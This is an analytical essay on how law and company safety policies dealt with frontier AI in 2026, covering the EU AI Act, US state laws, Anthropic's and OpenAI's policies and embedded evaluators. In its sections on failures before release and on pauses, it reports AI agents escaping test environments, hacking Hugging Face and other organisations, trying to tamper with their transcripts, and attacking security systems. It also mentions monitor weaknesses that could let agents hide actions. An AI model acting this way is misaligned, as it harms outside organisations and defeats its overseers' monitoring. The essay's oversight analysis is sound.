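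In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would go further than a hotline, and an inspectorate could later use shared test methods. But Bessent announced no common standard, and neither country has offered to let the other inspect its models.

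## How public law dealt with a moving target

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about advanced AI, but the European Union and several American states already have laws that apply to it. None of these laws depends on anyone declaring AGI. Most of the duties in them begin when a company releases a model. This suits a long series of public models, but a model that a company uses only for its own research may never trigger those duties.

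### How general-purpose models got into the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, treated AI much as EU law treats machinery or medical devices: a product's intended purpose determined the rules. The Act still regulates most AI this way. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, places strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and employment, and leaves most other software in a minimal-risk category.

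The same language model can rank job applicants and write bedtime stories, so a regulator cannot tell from the model alone which rules should apply. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating, and in December 2023 they agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models. In a draft from the negotiations, Algolia's *Article 52a*, the central rule has a number with a letter after it, presumably because the drafters had to fit it between two existing articles.

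Under these rules, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. Most must also prepare technical documents, though providers of some open-source models are exempt. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these extra duties.

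The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after its first draft. OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3 when that draft appeared, and the company released GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission gained that power. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the strict rules for high-risk products to December 2027 and August 2028. The core of the 2021 draft will therefore apply later than the rules for models, which negotiators added afterwards.

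### The compute threshold and how it ages

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such models at tens of millions of euros each and said that only a handful of companies made them.

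A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

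The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations, like the limits proposed for an international project, becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 2.5- to 10-fold a year, a dangerous ability that now takes $10^{27}$ operations to train will take only $10^{25}$ in two to five years. As budgets grow, more models also cross the threshold, including some well behind the leaders.

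These trends give the Commission reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold. The Act aims at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the threshold should rise as the frontier moves. But a regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for capability tests to supplement it. The power to designate smaller models helps catch some dangerous ones below the threshold, but somebody must first notice that a model is dangerous, a step the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

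Companies that modify someone else's model can also fall under the rules. Out-Law reports that a business becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power set as the threshold, though the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, knew of no such case. If three businesses modified a model in turn, each using a quarter of the threshold, none would become a provider under this test, even though together they would have added 75 percent of the threshold.

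Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, because "systemic risk" is a flexible category. Companies have reason to complain, since they cannot be sure what the Commission will decide. But a precise list of dangers from 2023 would have aged as badly as the number, and the flexibility lets the Commission respond to dangers that nobody had listed.

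### Whether the Act covers agents that escape from a test

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some asked developers of advanced models about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

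That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, printed with *Article 51*, excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Lawyers have therefore argued that the Act does not cover these tests. A Commission official partly agreed, saying in a quote in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the rules become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with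 Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the research exemption does not cover testing under real-world conditions.

The companies' reading is closer to the definition, at least for a model they have never sold. But the Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Including development would mean little if nothing before release counted. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when it was tested. A court may eventually have to decide, and if it sides with the companies, the Act will do little about dangers that arise before release.

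Ordinary internal use raises a related problem. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product and do not affect people's rights. The exemption plainly covers a model that sorts the company's meeting notes, but it is less clear whether it covers one that leads a quarter of the research behind the company's next product, as Anthropic says Claude does.

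In November, commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report also works only for incidents that a company notices, and according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

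By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. People familiar with the plans said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had fined neither company.

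### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from a model evading oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

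New York passed its RAISE Act and then rewrote it to follow California's law closely. The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Whom it covers | What creates the duties | A model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of models above $10^{25}$ operations, or that the Commission designates | Placing a model on the EU market, then serious incidents | Mostly outside the rules; disputed if it escapes |
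| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Training and revenue, then release and incidents | Covered by the published plan and the summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Covered by the published plan |

Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits, which SB 53 does not. Auditors can more easily check whether a company follows its own plan than whether the plan is good enough. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so an auditor who came once a year could arrive after several models had already been trained.

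The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it also exempts from some duties a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue because it sells nothing and works only towards superintelligence. The early writers would have looked at such a laboratory first. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, announced that its first product would be superintelligence. If such a company trained a model above California's limit, it would have to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would not have to publish a plan or tell the state about risks from internal use.

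California also defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground. Another ground covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and the attack might qualify there because the agents tried to tamper with their transcripts. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company could argue that it did not have to report the attack.

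SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a plan. The law is much better at producing information than at stopping developers, and it gives the state no power to suspend a model.

### Government testers and the voluntary review

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced models in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Testers who examine one model after another do not need a definition of AGI, and they can compare each model with the last. But neither institute can demand a model or block its release. If a company gave them a weaker version or too little time, they could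 only complain, and complaining would risk their access to the next model.

In June 2026, President Trump added a review centred on national security. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

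Because this threshold depends on ability, it does not become outdated as the EU's number does. But outsiders cannot see where it is set, and it covers only cybersecurity. The length of the review was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

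Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI soon limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed.

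OpenAI had a reason to cooperate with the review, which was less voluntary because the government had just shown that it could restrict access to models by other means. On 12 June, it had used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations.

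GPT-6 Astra went through the review before its release in September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes Altman as saying that the review was not mandatory, "But we of course did it", and notes that the White House has not published the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government asked for no changes. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials found the safeguards adequate or tested for too little. Europe had no equivalent check because the Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

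### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a copy described in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways". The accord seems to have no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. His displeasure may matter more after what happened to Anthropic, but it depends on what he cares about, and he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

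Five days later, Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, and will consider how agencies could use their existing powers to respond better to incidents. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due on 1 February 2027.

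So far the task force coordinates and advises, though it may sound like the body that early writers imagined taking charge at the decisive moment. Its name does not refer to any particular level of ability. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Federal notices might now use the term even for a spam filter, so it would be useless as a legal trigger.

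Congress could create stronger powers. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million. That is less than half a percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 percent. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so the bill is unlikely to become law while he is president.

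### Whether the law can act in time

Even a strong regulator needs time to collect evidence, hear the company's side and justify its decision. People who expect AI research to accelerate doubt that governments will have that time, and the EU's first case gives them some support. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents began the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. If the Commission opens formal proceedings in December or January, it will have taken five or six months just to start a formal investigation. An ability that doubles every four months grows 2.4- to 2.8-fold in that time.

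The Commission only gained its enforcement powers in August and had never used them before, so its next case could go faster. Virkkunen has said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She is right that the EU can inspect a model on the European market or order its withdrawal without passing another law. The Commission could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify an emergency order, and its scientific panel could warn it early.

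The American export order against Anthropic shows that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power. But acting that quickly had drawbacks. Anthropic had reportedly worked with the government on Fable's security flaws before release, and officials had raised no objection when it announced its plans. The order restricted foreigners' access, which is a poor substitute for finding and fixing a dangerous ability, and it also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the government's concern. A legal power designed for AI could specify what a company must fix and how it can appeal.

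The harder problem is that these powers mainly restrict access to a model. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, its developer in California could still use it to build the next one, and would have more computing power to do so because it had fewer customers to serve. The threat of losing European revenue might persuade the developer to stop, but would be less likely to if the developer believed it was a few months from a decisive lead. California's law covers internal use, but it requires only a summary every three months and gives no power to suspend that use. If abilities double every four months, they grow almost 1.7-fold between summaries.

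A legislature could close this gap by requiring companies to notify a regulator before they use a new model heavily in their own research, and by letting the regulator pause that use while it investigates. Chan and colleagues' proposal for tests before internal deployment is similar. Such a law would need to define heavy use, perhaps as a share of the company's computing power, and it would delay some useful research even when nothing was wrong. But it would not depend on a model's release or on anyone recognising AGI, so it could apply even to a laboratory with no customers.

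## How company safety policies held up in 2026

No legislature has yet let a regulator pause a company's internal use of a model, so developers mostly write their own rules for internal use. Those rules faced their hardest test so far in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI's Astra reached the top danger level in the company's framework, and AI agents at both companies got into other organisations' computers. Capability thresholds meant the companies didn't have to decide whether they had built AGI. But most of the year's pauses followed incidents, and no threshold had required them.

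### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic said in its first policy, from 2023, that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

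Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from stronger ones it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the stronger ones on its own. One of these is that, once AI can greatly speed up AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models and that even its chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic's own plan for that point is more modest, and includes ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work. The company also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

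Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, the research threshold that Anthropic may now be crossing. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

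Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that people who worry about races fear most. If Anthropic has five close rivals and each has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, there is only a 33 percent chance that all five will have them. The promise to make use of a lead has the same weakness as OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, because it applies only when one developer is clearly ahead.

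Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. As with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not tell whether its models posed a serious biological risk. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but its uncertainty made its case weak, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also cited a RAND report that found protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

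The ambiguity is a real problem, but Anthropic had handled it by applying safeguards whenever it could not rule out a danger, and says this was feasible at reasonable cost. Ambiguity therefore better explains why the thresholds failed to persuade others than why the company gave up the pause. The competitive argument is stronger, because the danger may fall little when one team withdraws from a crowded race, as in the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

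A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to, and competition is a major one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy committed the company in advance to resist later pressure. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change as it learned. That justifies revising a test or a safeguard, but anyone who had tolerated the company's work because of the pledge could reasonably have expected the pledge to survive competition.

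### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its thresholds, so its handling of Astra shows more directly what such thresholds can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company had been planning as though each new model might reach "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI took another 25 days to decide that Astra had reached that level.

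In those weeks OpenAI faced a familiar problem with tests, because Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws but might have seen some of the answers in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts tested the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is much more direct evidence of danger than a benchmark score, and biologists could not safely run a comparable test.

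The rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of the 2023 original. It requires strong safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. The table shows which of OpenAI's decisions followed from these rules and which had other reasons.

| 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Treat a new model as High and add cyber safeguards | Yes, once OpenAI chose to treat the model as High |
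| After the July incident | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | No |
| 7 August | Stop internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | In spirit; OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra was Critical |
| August | Hold back its largest planned training run, until the 28th | No |
| 1 September | Declare Astra Critical | Yes, on the evidence it had |
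| From 3 September | Release Astra, with advanced cyber features for selected testers only | It required adequate safeguards, and OpenAI chose which |
| 20 September | Pause training and tool use for its most capable models | No |

The threshold worked well as an alarm. OpenAI recognised the level within weeks, said so publicly and tightened its controls before it was sure, which the Microsoft contract's AGI clause never led anyone to do. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The largest run restarted four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical, so the declaration itself did not stop any major training.

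The framework also left OpenAI to judge when its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A critic objected at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure the company had to be, and so did not commit it to much.

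Astra's refusals show why this matters. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99 percent. Astra was clearly better, and OpenAI also had classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model did not refuse. But the framework gave outsiders no figure for checking whether 91.5 percent was enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

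Critical is the top of the scale, so a successor much more dangerous than Astra would get the same rating and cross no new threshold. That gives OpenAI a practical reason to look for further limits, as it did with its November proposal on perplexity.

### Failures before release

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training reached external systems without authorisation. The companies had not yet released some of the models involved to the public. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

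These failures expose a gap in iterative deployment. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The public therefore had a better-protected version than OpenAI was using in its own research. OpenAI could have learned how those safeguards performed from years of watching customers, but it would have learned little about agents running without them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about outside testers, who until recently often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. The attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it.

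OpenAI expanded its monitoring and testing after the episode. It had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every training or test run in which models could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that the extra checks use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they monitor. It also built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56 percent of simulated runs, and Astra never did.

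Even good monitoring leaves agents time to act. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In the hour these two steps can take, 1,200 agents each taking one action every ten seconds would take 432,000 actions. The system can also stop some activity automatically, but a company that relies on people to make the final decision needs containment that holds for at least an hour.

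On 20 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI had described its stronger protections, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that another system, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had shelved its planned October public release. These incidents give some support to Zvi Mowshowitz's warning that precautions can work for one model and fail for the next, though the tests may have differed.

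### How the pauses ended

OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could reasonably have believed training was still paused.

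The repairs are also hard to check. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this (The Straits Times).

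Anthropic's pause was narrower. It said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It does not seem to have announced a separate end date, but METR found that it finished training another model between September and October, so its main work cannot have stopped for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within weeks of the date it had planned for GPT-6.1.

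The two OpenAI pauses lasted a total of 25 days. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 15 percent in that time, and OpenAI continued some of its work during the pauses. The company later said it had lost ground to competitors by pausing, which supports Anthropic's argument that acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But both companies acted alone, without a clear lead or a rule that forced them to. In February, Anthropic had treated a long halt by one careful company as futile. A halt of a few weeks to repair a known fault proved feasible, and a policy could require one after any serious escape.

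### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

A standing body can act without waiting for a threshold to be crossed or an incident to occur. OpenAI has such a body in its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which has controlled the new for-profit company since the October 2025 restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring on conditions set out in a memorandum. Under these conditions, the Foundation must staff and fund a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

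The committee has strong powers on paper, but the people above it have divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum required one more director who served only the nonprofit. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay gave "slow takeoff" its testable definition. He knows the technical dangers far better than most company directors, but he and the other independent member, Zico Kolter, would need four of the nine to vote with them to form a majority.

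OpenAI did not mention the Foundation or its committee in its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September on the pauses and Astra. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the directors ordered anything, approved what managers had decided or were only told about it. The critics also doubt that a few part-time directors can supervise a company of this size, and point out that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

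Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack one of 80 known incidents and accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The court has not yet ruled. Bonta had accepted the Foundation's control as a safeguard a year earlier, but he evidently did not think it was enough.

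Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic consults the Trust about changes to the policy and the choice of outside reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send the Trust their decision afterward.

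Both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals would impose much of the risk anyway. This gives the Trust a veto where the revised policy is weakest, but the company's managers will usually judge how heavily the decision relies on that argument. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether the Trust has ever refused approval or forced a change.

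### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As a first step, he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This measure is the most direct response to the summer's incidents because the evaluators could examine a model during training.

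Anthropic began by hosting six independent evaluators from METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as employees who assess risk. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

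OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, the day Bonta sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the assessors were good choices but did not think their terms met Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture |
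| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and monitoring records from that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models and training records for four months; approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, documents and staff for six weeks |
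| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff some of the assessors may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. This is a serious limit, because an assessor who can examine only what the company selects is unlikely to find what it has overlooked. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo, one of the assessors, can at least publish unfavourable findings and say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something an employee told it.

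Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. METR is more independent, and its November study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot from internal records, though the company's redactions limit what they can share.

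Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk, because they cannot easily find out what employees are afraid to mention. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

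Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Neither company has announced that an evaluator may stop a training run. If Apollo finds something serious in the first week of its four months at OpenAI, it can tell the company's managers, but they will decide whether to stop training.
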